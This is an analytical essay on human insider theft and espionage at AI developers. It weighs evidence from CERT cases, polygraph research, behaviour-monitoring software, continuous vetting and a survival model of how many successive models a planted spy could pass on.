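Employees who steal from companies tend to do it for different reasons and at a different time than spies do. Most of the systematic evidence comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which collects cases of crime by insiders. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) covers 48 thefts that US prosecutors took to court. In 27 of them the thief acted mostly alone, to take the material to a new job or a side business. In the other 21 a leader recruited other insiders to help. According to a chapter of the programme's handbook on the publisher's site InformIT, such thieves want an advantage in business, and very few want to sell what they take.

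Many of the lone thieves seem to have felt that the work they took was theirs. Three-quarters took material from their own area of responsibility, and 41% did so after signing an agreement about who owned it. An engineer who wants a copy of his own work for his next job doesn't need to steal it until he is about to leave.

*Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) reported that more than half of the thieves in 48 cases took at least something within 30 days of leaving. The researchers then tried to work out how far back an employer should look when someone resigns. Only 26 of the 93 thefts in their database had exact dates for both the last theft and the departure. They fitted a geometric distribution to these 26, which assumes that, counting back from the last day at work, each day has about a 2% chance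 of being the day of the last theft if no later day was. On this model, the last theft comes about seven weeks before departure on average, and about 70% of last thefts fall within the final 60 days. The researchers acknowledged that the fit was poor, but used the model because 26 cases were too few to rely on directly.

The 70% figure describes only when each person last stole, so it doesn't show how long they had been stealing. An employee who copied files every month for eight years and one who copied everything on the final afternoon would both have a last theft within 60 days of leaving. The 26 cases include only people who had left before anyone discovered the theft, so they exclude anyone caught while still employed. The programme also treats national security espionage as a separate crime.

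In one case described in *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), an engineer at a car manufacturer downloaded design specifications nearly two years before he left, and used them to look for work at competitors. The night before he left, he downloaded thousands more documents. Because his last theft came one day before he left, the measure misses almost two years of earlier stealing.

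### Thefts for foreign buyers

Collins and colleagues studied 29 cases in which an insider used computers to steal from an organisation in the United States for the benefit of one abroad. Linwei Ding's case would fit this sample well. More than 70% of the insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for a domestic beneficiary. The beneficiary knew of the theft or took part in it in 18 cases, and in 6 of these it had approached the insider first and provided money or technical help. Most of the insiders stole shortly before they resigned or took another position.

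Two of the cases look much more like espionage. In one, a senior research engineer at a manufacturer gave a lecture in his country of birth, and a company there offered him work as a consultant. Over more than five years it paid him more than $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets. In the other, a research and development associate made more than fifteen trips to hand over material to a foreign competitor for cash. Neither man was working for a government, as far as the published accounts show, but both repeatedly supplied a paying customer, and neither was moving to another job.

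Information from the buyer's side exposed them. The first employer learned of the theft when it interviewed a former employee of the foreign company for a job. In the second case, the competitor's technology improved suspiciously fast, and a colleague reported the associate. Ames and Hanssen were also at risk from people and documents in Moscow. An AI developer might notice that a rival's models had improved too quickly, but this would be a weak signal because the whole industry is improving quickly and researchers often reach similar ideas independently.

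### How AI staff compare with these groups

Like the thieves in CERT's files, people at AI developers are mostly engineers and researchers in private companies, with legitimate access to valuable files and good prospects of a job with a competitor. For an ordinary dishonest employee at an AI company, the best guess is probably a theft close to resignation, and xAI's complaint against its former engineer fits that pattern. These studies are much less useful for a source working for a foreign state, who would have a reason to stay and would not need a new employer to make use of the material.

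The spies in PERSEREC's data resemble a spy at an AI developer in their relationship with a foreign buyer, but many of them worked in very different places. Soldiers and sailors make up much of the Cold War list. Herbig's most recent group is closer to the staff of an AI company. Half of its members were 40 or older when they began spying, and 35% of those whose education she could establish had postgraduate degrees. A growing share were contractors or had no security clearance. China was the most common recipient, with 15 attempts or deliveries, followed by Russia with 9 and Cuba with 7.

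The biggest difference between government and AI developers is probably how long people stay in the job. Ames and Hanssen each served for at least 25 years, whereas Ding left Google within five and the xAI engineer left his company within two. A source who leaves after two years can't last five years as a spy there, even if nobody suspects them. The share of government spies who lasted five years, 25% to 42%, is therefore likely too high an estimate for an AI developer, unless a handler could persuade the source to turn down other job offers.

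Other differences would help a spy at an AI company last longer. Government spies had to get through security clearances, periodic re-investigations and, in some agencies, polygraph tests, and the FBI had a standing duty to look for them. These measures often failed, but an AI company has fewer of them and cannot tap telephones. It has better computer logs than the FBI had in the 1980s, but they help only if somebody reads them.

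Taylor and Snow thought in 1997 that long spying operations would become less useful, partly because technology was changing so fast that foreign services would need quick results. They were writing about recruiting people through seduction and slow cultivation, and they may well have been right about those methods. The argument is weaker for a source who is already in place.

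## Tests of methods for catching insiders

How long a spy lasts depends partly on how good the employer is at detecting spies. Inquiries, court cases and databases are a poor guide to this because they cover only spies who were eventually found. Researchers need to know in advance who is guilty to measure a detection method, so most tests use mock crimes or simulated companies. Governments also publish a few figures on the checks they run on their own staff.

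### The polygraph as a screening test

A polygraph records bodily processes such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions and judges from the charts whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the best-known review of whether this works for screening employees. Its committee measured accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, typically a mock crime.

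Screening employees is harder than questioning them about a known incident, because the examiner must ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. An honest employee may not be sure of the answer. Only four of the 57 studies imitated screening, and the one field study of real screening was consistent with the committee's expectation that screening would be less accurate.

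A National Research Council committee measured the accuracy of polygraph tests as the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. On this index, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The median across 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86, but the committee thought that laboratory studies overstate real accuracy. The people in those studies had no training in deceiving the test, and the committee feared that it would do worse against professional spies.

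To show what this means for an employer, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an index of 0.90, which was higher than it thought realistic. Examiners can set the test strictly to catch most spies, or leniently so that few loyal people fail.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
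| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the strict setting, about one in 200 of the employees who fail is a spy. On the lenient setting, about one in 20 is, and the test is right about more than 99.5% of employees but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on for screening. The Energy Department, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted the review, later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

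Defenders of screening reply that catching liars is only part of its purpose, and the committee largely agreed. It thought polygraph screening probably deters some people from spying or from applying for the job, and prompts others to admit what they have done. These benefits come from people's belief that the test works, so they don't depend on its accuracy. But the committee warned that the same belief could lead an agency to relax its other security measures.

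Deterrence also won't shorten the career of a source who has already accepted the risk, although it reduces the number of people who start spying. Admissions can shorten a career, but no one has published a good estimate of how many spies have confessed because of a routine test.

A long-serving spy would face the test more than once. If each result were independent of the last, a spy who took the lenient test twice in ten years would have a 36% chance of failing at least once. The strict test would raise this to 96%, but nearly 3,000 of the 9,990 loyal employees would also fail at least once. The real gain from repeating the test is probably smaller, because whatever lets someone pass once may well do so again. Aldrich Ames passed twice while spying, and Ana Montes also passed.

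Most AI developers in the United States could not copy this programme, because a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs.

### Why rare spies produce mostly false alarms

The committee's table is an example of the base-rate problem. When very few people in a group are guilty, even a good test flags mostly innocent people, because innocent people far outnumber guilty ones.

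Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff and two of them are spies. Every month it runs a check that flags 80% of spies and 1% of everyone else, which is far better than the polygraph. On average the check flags 1.6 spies and 50 innocent people a month, so about 3% of the people it flags are spies. With no spies on staff, it would still flag 50 people a month, so the security team can learn almost nothing from the number of flags about whether there is a spy.

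The number of innocent people the team must clear depends on whether the check flags the same ones each time. If it does, perhaps because their jobs involve odd hours or large files, the team can clear 50 people once and ignore later flags on them, but it would also ignore any spy among them. If the check flags innocent people at random, it will flag about 570 of them at least once in a year.

This check would flag a spy almost at once, with only a 4% chance of missing the same spy two months running. The spy could still stay in place because the reviewers would have to recognise one guilty person among 50 innocent ones. If they did so in only one of every 50 reviews of a spy, the monthly chance of being caught would be 1.6%, and half of all spies would still be there after about three and a half years. Flagging every spy every month would cut this only to a little under three years. If the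 reviewers instead recognised the spy in one of every ten reviews, half would be gone in about eight months.

A second check that uses different evidence can help, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it were as accurate as the first and covered only the people the first had flagged, an average of about 1.3 spies and 0.5 innocent people would remain flagged each month. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods in this way but found no serious studies of it.

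### Software that looks for unusual behaviour

Many companies record what staff do on their computers, and software can search these records for unusual behaviour. One common method is to learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) uses this method. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, only on records without malicious activity.

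Real records of insiders are scarce and private, so most researchers use simulated ones. Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme publishes a dataset of logons, emails, file access, web browsing and storage device use at invented companies. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version, r4.2, has 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million recorded activities over a year and a half. Experts added 7,316 malicious activities by 70 of the employees. A larger version, r5.2, has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious.

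These companies probably have far more insiders than any real employer. The table applies the hypothetical monthly check described above, which flags 80% of insiders and 1% of other staff, to four groups of staff.

| Group | Staff | Insiders | Insiders flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 56 | 9 | 86% |
| CERT r5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 79 | 19 | 81% |
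| The polygraph committee's example | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| The invented AI developer | 5,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |

The check is the same in every row. A researcher could truthfully report that most of its alarms on r4.2 were correct, but nearly all of its alarms would be wrong at a company that bought it.

Some studies judge each activity instead of each person, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. *Insight-LLM*, for example, trains on the records for 2010 and tests on those for the first half of 2011. In r4.2, only about one activity in 4,500 is malicious. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent activity in 1,000 would produce about 1,800 false alarms a month in a company of 1,000 people.

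The simulated staff also differ from the staff of an AI developer. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a newer simulated dataset, lists the weaknesses of CERT's dataset. Its insiders behave in only a few ways, its records from different systems may not agree, and nobody can generate new cases for a company of another size. CERT's dataset also contains no workplace chat, code reviews or shared project pages, where a large share of an AI developer's algorithmic insights would be.

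The CERT data is weakest on long careers because it covers only eighteen months, so it can't contain a spy who has behaved the same way for eight years. Researchers know which employees in the data are innocent and can train detection software on their records alone, but a real company can't be sure its records are clean. If a source was already passing on secrets when the company installed the software, the software would learn to treat that spying as normal. It should therefore do better against a recruited source, whose behaviour may change after recruitment, than against a placed source, who was spying from the first day.

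Existing data on real activity is small or narrow. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses two such datasets. TWOS covers 24 people in a competition that researchers held to produce the data. The other contains anonymized logon records that Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015. Neither records real spies passing on secrets over several years.

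### Language models as detectors

Since 2025 researchers have also tried using language models to read workplace records. Besides counting logons, a language model can read messages and documents, which could help catch thefts that involve no unusual amount of data. So far these studies have tested the models only on tasks much easier than finding a spy.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to write computer log messages, 1% of which contained signs of an insider threat, and then had language models look for those signs. That share was about 45 times as high as in the CERT r4.2 dataset. Because models wrote the signs, a good score would not show that a model can recognise what a real spy does.

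*Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) compared how models and people rated the sentiment of reviews on job sites. Their ratings differed widely on only 5 of 385 reviews, or 1.3%. This is good evidence that models can judge the tone of a complaint about an employer, but not that they can find insiders, since many people complain about their employers and very few spy on them.

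A company also needs to know why the software flagged somebody. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* examined the methods researchers use to explain what happens inside such models. It found that someone who already knew the outcome could erase or reverse a conclusion by making a small choice in the analysis. The FBI made a similar mistake without software when it pursued Brian Kelley.

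In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) considered using AI to watch for insiders at nuclear sites. They thought it could monitor continuously and notice patterns that people miss, but they noted the shortage of data and new risks, including misuse and new targets for attackers. The risk of creating a new target would matter at an AI developer, where attackers could steal a lot from a monitoring system able to read everyone's files and messages.

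### Continuous vetting of cleared staff

The largest real programme of this kind covers people with US security clearances and, increasingly, other federal staff. The government used to re-examine cleared people only every six years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret, according to a 2017 document cited by Jones in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site.

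Under continuous vetting, computers continually check records about each person and alert officials when something new appears. The checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, crime, credit and public records, according to *Continuous Vetting*, a page from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the government's background investigations. The Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and that agencies had by then enrolled 78% of the people they mean to cover.

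The best evidence that continuous vetting acts earlier than periodic reinvestigation is two examples that DCSA's director gave reporters, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). One employee had an arrest warrant out for attempted murder, and DCSA received the alert five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due. Another was under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation, and the alert came three days after enrolment, when the next reinvestigation might have been eight years away.

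Neither person was a spy, and in both cases another authority already suspected them. Continuous vetting passes such suspicions on quickly, but there are none to pass on when nobody suspects the spy. The financial checks are more promising, because large unexplained payments leave records even then. Those checks would do little against an unpaid spy who acts out of conviction or under pressure. Financial records also help only if someone follows them up, which the CIA was slow to do with Ames.

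Alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the fiscal year ending September 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), testimony from the office that audits the government for Congress. The increase does not necessarily mean more wrongdoing. In the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024), officials attributed an earlier rise to a large batch of files, adjustments to the data sources and more people reporting on themselves. Jones estimates from an official chart without printed values that new alerts fell by more than half at the end of 2025.

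Jones also cites an official rate for that quarter of 1.13 new alerts per 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would get about 19 alerts a month, fewer than the 50 in the invented example. Most would be accurate, in that the person's debt or arrest would be real. But almost none would have anything to do with spying, and someone would still have to look into each of them.

Investigating alerts is becoming a bottleneck. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) records that pending cases arising from alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which keeps its own count, handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. The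 department rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium risk and 2%, or about 10,000 alerts, high risk.

The government does not publish in these reports how many clearances it has withdrawn or spies it has found because of continuous vetting. Many of the figures it does collect are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics from seven agencies and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the figures on the speed of the clearance process, 86% were inaccurate, and officials told the auditors that they used only these figures to assess progress towards their goals. DCSA says it is now collecting more information on how it resolves alerts. Until it publishes some of this, nobody outside government can tell whether continuous vetting catches spies sooner.

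### When each method could act

| Method | What sets it off | When it could act | Secrets it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | Reactions to an examiner's questions | At hiring or the next scheduled test | Any |
| Continuous vetting | Debts, unexplained money, arrests, travel | When a record appears, possibly in the first year | Any |
| Behaviour software | Departures from normal activity | When spying changes what the person does on a computer | Those taken through company systems |
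| Alarm on large copies | Movement of a very large amount of data | At each large copy | Weights and large collections of files |
| Review at resignation | Activity in the last weeks of a job | When the person leaves | Those taken through company systems |

Polygraphs and continuous vetting could in principle catch spies in their first years of spying, before they have passed on many models. Both examine the person rather than the theft, so it doesn't matter whether the secret is a terabyte of weights or a single sentence. But the base-rate problem affects them more than the other methods, because debts, foreign trips and nervousness are common among people who have never spied.

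Software that monitors staff behaviour could also detect a spy early, but it has the least evidence when the spy's secrets come from documents the job already requires them to read. A researcher working on the next model is normally in this position. Compartmentalization would limit what each job requires people to read, so reading anything else would stand out more.

An alarm on large copies goes off only when someone moves the data, but it can pick out theft much more easily than behaviour software can. As RAND pointed out, few employees need to copy out all of a model's weights. If staff do so ten times a month for legitimate reasons, a security team can ask about all ten, but it could not ask about the millions of ordinary actions that behaviour software has to sort. A source who passed on only insights might never set off the alarm.

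A review at resignation is suited to catching an engineer who takes files to the next job, a common pattern in CERT's cases. But a spy who has supplied a foreign service for years would by then have passed on everything but the latest work.

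## Estimating how many models one insider could supply

A simple formula can estimate how many successive models one source would supply, based on the risks that build up over time, the risk from each theft and the chance that the source leaves the job. Nobody has published measurements of these risks at an AI developer, so all the input values below are illustrative.

### The formula

| Input | Meaning | Values chosen for illustration |
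|---|---|---|
| *T* | Years between new models | 0.25, then 1 |
| *h* | Yearly rate at which someone catches the source between transfers | 0.2 |
| *m* | Yearly rate at which the source leaves or loses access | 0.33 |
| *p* | Chance that the developer stops a given transfer | 0.02, then 0.20 |

A rate of 0.2 a year means that a source would last five years on average if being caught between transfers were the only danger. A rate of 0.33 a year means an average of about three years before the source leaves or loses access. The two rates add up to 0.53 a year, so a source facing both risks would last just under two years on average.

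If sources leave at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance that one lasts *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.53, 59% of sources would still be in place after one year. The share who leave would be 41% rather than 53%, because a source who has left cannot leave again.

To supply the next model, a source must last until it exists and then get it out. The chance of doing both is

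*q* = (1 − *p*) × e^(−(*h* + *m*)*T*)

With a new model every three months, the source has an 87.6% chance of lasting until the next one. The developer has a 2% chance of stopping a transfer, so multiplying by 0.98 gives a *q* of about 0.858.

The chance of supplying at least two models is *q* × *q*, the chance of at least three is *q* × *q* × *q*, and so on. Adding up all these chances gives the expected number of models:

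*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = *q*/(1 − *q*)

The formula gives 0.858/0.142, or about 6 models. It leaves out whatever the source hands over at the start, which for Ames and Hanssen included some of their most damaging material. It also assumes that a stopped transfer ends the spying.

Sources would supply an average of 6 further models, but the number varies widely. About 14% would supply none, and slightly more than half would supply four or fewer. About 16% would supply at least twelve, which takes three years, and 5% would supply at least twenty. These few long careers raise the average.

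### What changes when *p* or *T* changes

| Time between models | Models supplied, *p* = 0.02 | Models supplied, *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 days (OpenAI's average on the broad count) | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 months | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 0.9 |

If a new model appears every three months, raising *p* from 0.02 to 0.20 cuts the number of models a spy could supply from about 6 to about 2.3. Over a year of four transfers, a 20% risk per transfer gives the developer a 59% chance of stopping at least one, compared with 8% at a 2% risk.

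With *p* at 0.02, lengthening the time between models from three months to a year cuts the number of models supplied from about 6 to about 1.4, but the source does not get caught any sooner. The last successful transfer comes about a year and a half after the start in the first case and slightly earlier in the second, so the recipient follows the developer's work for roughly the same time. Ten point releases could cover the same eighteen months of research as one or two major generations. The number of models therefore depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a model, and the length of time is a better measure of the loss.

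When *p* is 0.20, faster releases shorten the spying. The last successful transfer comes after about eleven months on average if models appear once a year, and after about seven if they appear every three months. The spy still supplies more models when releases are faster, but the expected number cannot exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 49 when *p* is 0.02 and 4 when it is 0.20. A fast release schedule therefore helps a spy much less at a developer that is good at stopping transfers.

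### Why weights and insights need different values of *p*

The higher value suits weights at a company that watches for large copies. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, compares the data a thief would have to move each month. It assumes two terabytes for weights and one kilobyte, a short paragraph of text, for the most useful recent insights. It describes the insights as about a million times smaller, but its own figures differ by a factor of two billion.

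The lower value suits insights, which can leave a company without anyone copying a file. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that one expert can tell another some algorithmic trade secrets in ten minutes and save the recipient months of experiments.

The size of the weights protects them only if someone is monitoring for theft. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that a flaw in the company's systems would have let any employee take model weights undetected, and that managers knew about it for months without fixing it. This is one unnamed person's account, but if it is accurate, *p* for weights at OpenAI was close to zero at the time.

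*p* is not always tiny for insights either. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and the US authorities charged one of its engineers with planting it. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the charge is under a law on recording and that the engineer has not so far been accused of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. If the allegation is true, the engineer had to plant a device to learn what executives were saying, a risk that a researcher passing on their own work would not have to take.

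Insights also need to be measured in a different unit from weights. A source who misses one model's weights has failed to supply that model, but a source who passes on insights may lose little by missing a model, since methods carry over between models.

### Several sources

Suppose a foreign service has three sources at one developer, and exposing one doesn't expose the others. Ignoring the risk from transfers, each has about a 20% chance of still being in place after three years. The chance that all three have gone is 0.796 × 0.796 × 0.796, or just over 50%, so the chance that at least one remains is just under 50%. With ten sources, the chance that at least one remains would be about 90%.

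Better concealment helps the service less than this. Halving the rate at which its only source might be caught, from 0.2 to 0.1, would raise the chance of that source lasting three years only from 20% to 28%.

A service can also replace the sources it loses, as Walker did with Whitworth. The average number of hidden activities under way is the number that start each year multiplied by their average length in years. Kaplan (2012) applied this rule to terror plots in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*. He dated 30 plots between September 2001 and June 2011, or about 3.06 a year, and estimated that they lasted 270 days on average, which gave an average of 2.26 plots in progress. Adding five plots that he could not date raised the average to 2.64.

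With *h* and *m* as above, a source at an AI developer lasts 1.9 years on average, again ignoring transfers. A service that gained one new source a year would have about 1.9 in place on average. If the sources started at random times, it would have at least one about 85% of the time, or about 61% of the time if it gained one every two years. A developer that removed every source within two years could still be losing secrets most of the time.

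A gap in the supply would set the recipient back. RAND cites evidence that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a recipient that lost its source for a year and made no progress of its own would need nearly three times as much computing as the developer to train an equally good model.

The figure for three sources assumes they are independent. *Decade of the Spy* notes that, apart from the Walker ring and another led by Clyde Lee Conrad, most of the new American spies of the 1980s worked alone. But spies who have never met can share a handler or appear in the same files. Ames exposed more than ten people spying for the United States in a single delivery, and a defector from a foreign service could likewise expose its sources at an AI company.

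In the extreme case, whatever exposes one source exposes them all, though each still leaves the job independently. The chance that at least one of three sources remains after three years then falls from just under 50% to 41%. With ten sources it falls from 90% to 54%, and adding more would never raise it above 55%. Catching one member of a large network could therefore help a developer far more than catching a lone source, if investigators follow the connections.

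### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps a new model every three months.

| Assumption | Models supplied, *p* = 0.02 | Models supplied, *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Catching takes two stages, with the same five-year average | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| *h* halves after the first year | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| *h* is half as high throughout | 7.3 | 2.6 |
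| Nobody is ever caught between transfers | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| The source never leaves or loses access | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| The source's job reaches only half the models | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| A stopped transfer loses that model but does not end the spying | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The formula assumes constant rates, so a source runs the same risk in the fifth year as in the first. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a theoretical model in which evidence accumulates. The model covers decoy files and systems that nobody needs for ordinary work, and it flags a person after two or three contacts with them. It still assumes a constant rate between one contact and the next, and the paper recommends checking this assumption against real behaviour. Kaplan also used a two-stage curve for terror plots, under which few end in the first weeks. Applying such a curve to the time until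 a source is caught raises the expected number of models from 6.1 to 6.9, a small change compared with the effect of *p* or *T*.

PERSEREC's figures on known American spies suggest that spying is most likely to end in its first year. Between 22% and 29% of those who passed something, depending on the period, lasted less than a year. After that, the yearly chance of ending fell to about 15% for those who began before 1980, 14% for those who began in the 1980s and 23% for those who began later. Herbig considered her cases too few for advanced statistics, so these differences are rough.

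The falling rate could mean that spies learn from experience, or that careless spies tend to be caught first. Suppose that half of all spies are careless, with an *h* of 0.38, and half are careful, with an *h* of 0.02, so the average starts at 0.2. After three years, if nobody leaves, about three-quarters of the spies not yet caught are careful, and the average has fallen to about 0.11. Under either explanation, the remaining spies are harder to catch. But in the formula, halving *h* after the first year raises the number of models only from 6.1 to 6.8, because the spy may still leave.

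The share of spies in PERSEREC's data who lasted five years implies that spying ended at a rate of between 0.17 and 0.28 a year, so 0.2 is a reasonable starting value for *h*. But that is probably too high as a rate of being caught, because the data include people who quit or lost access and exclude spies whom nobody has found.

Leaving out spies who were never caught could double the estimate of *h*. In an invented example, the authorities catch twenty spies after an average of five years each, which is twenty catches in a hundred years of spying, or 0.2 per year. If ten more spy for ten years each and retire unnoticed, the true rate is twenty catches in two hundred years, or 0.1 per year. Halving *h* in this way raises the expected number of models to 7.3.

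When *p* is low, keeping the source in the job lengthens a spy's career more than any other change. A source who was never caught between transfers would supply about 9 models, while one who never left or lost access would supply nearly 14. Staff turnover may therefore limit the loss more than detection does. A value of *m* taken from ordinary employees could be too high for a source whose handler wants them to stay.

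**Jobs that reach only some models.** If a source's job gives access to only half of the models, the number supplied falls by nearly half when *p* is 0.02, but only from 2.3 to 1.7 when *p* is 0.20. The drop is smaller in the second case because each transfer carries a high risk of being caught, and a source with access to fewer models takes that risk less often.

How much an employee can see depends on the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. If so, a spy among OpenAI's engineers could probably have followed the methods behind most new models. One person told the newspaper that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in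 August, which may have narrowed that access.

With *p* at 0.20, letting the source survive a failed transfer makes the biggest change in the table, raising the number of models from 2.3 to 5.6. The source would survive if a system blocked a suspicious copy but nobody investigated who tried to make it.

### Published estimates of spies at AI developers

Dean's forecast gives the most specific figures. It covers a fictional leading American company and starts by assuming that 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 people with access to the company's most useful secrets, or about five people, are leaking them to China as spies or under pressure. The share peaks at 1% in 2026, or about 20 of the 2,000 or so people expected to have access that year. The company later cuts the group to 200 and then to about 100, and the last spy loses access.

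The starting figure comes from the Manhattan Project, where Dean estimates that roughly the same share of the thousand most important staff were spies. That is only one precedent, and several of the Los Alamos spies were Communists who wanted to help the Soviet Union. The forecast also drew on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, which record what specialists expect, not how many spies there are.

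The formula can help check these numbers. If sources last 1.9 years on average, a foreign service would need two to three new ones a year to keep five in place, and more than ten a year to keep twenty. With twenty sources and an *h* of 0.2, the developer or the authorities would catch about four a year. Prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone at an AI developer with passing on successive models for a state. Either there are far fewer than twenty sources, or *h* is far below 0.2, or the cases end without public charges.

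Other assessments give a level of confidence but no number of spies. Harris and Harris say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI developers. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, and a former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence gave them the same judgement. But they name few of their sources, publish no cases to count, and were arguing for much tighter security.

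Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after working at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that China had spies at both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. If the two companies are equally likely to have spies, independently of each other, each has about a 95% chance of having at least one. If spies also start at random times, each company would have an average of about three in place. This is well below Dean's peak, though both figures rest on judgement.

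People make similar claims about governments. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Eric O'Neill, who worked on the Hanssen case as an FBI investigator, thinks there is an undetected spy inside the US government. His belief is plausible, given how long Manuel Rocha went unnoticed, but it doesn't help us estimate how many undetected spies there are.

After the arrest at OpenAI, security consultant Randy Watt told reporters, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," according to Mint. He gave no evidence for the ratio, and the engineer's lawyer called the alleged conduct out of character. The ratio can still be tested against the formula for the share of spies found within *t* years, which is 1 − e^(−*ht*) if the detection rate *h* is constant. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set (2018)*, a statistical review, describes how to infer a hidden total from the number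 found.

With the illustrative *h* of 0.2, investigators would find about 45% of sources within three years, if none had left. One arrest would then suggest about two sources in total, one of them still undiscovered. For one arrest to suggest six undiscovered sources, *h* would have to be about 0.05. One arrest could mean a few sources who are fairly easy to catch or many who are hard to catch, so a count of arrests gives an estimate only if the catch rate is already known.

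Information from inside the investigations could help tell the two apart. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) estimated the number of undetected terror threats in an area from how busy undercover agents were. A similar estimate for AI developers would need figures on how many leads their security teams and the FBI pursue and how many turn out to be real. Neither has published these figures.
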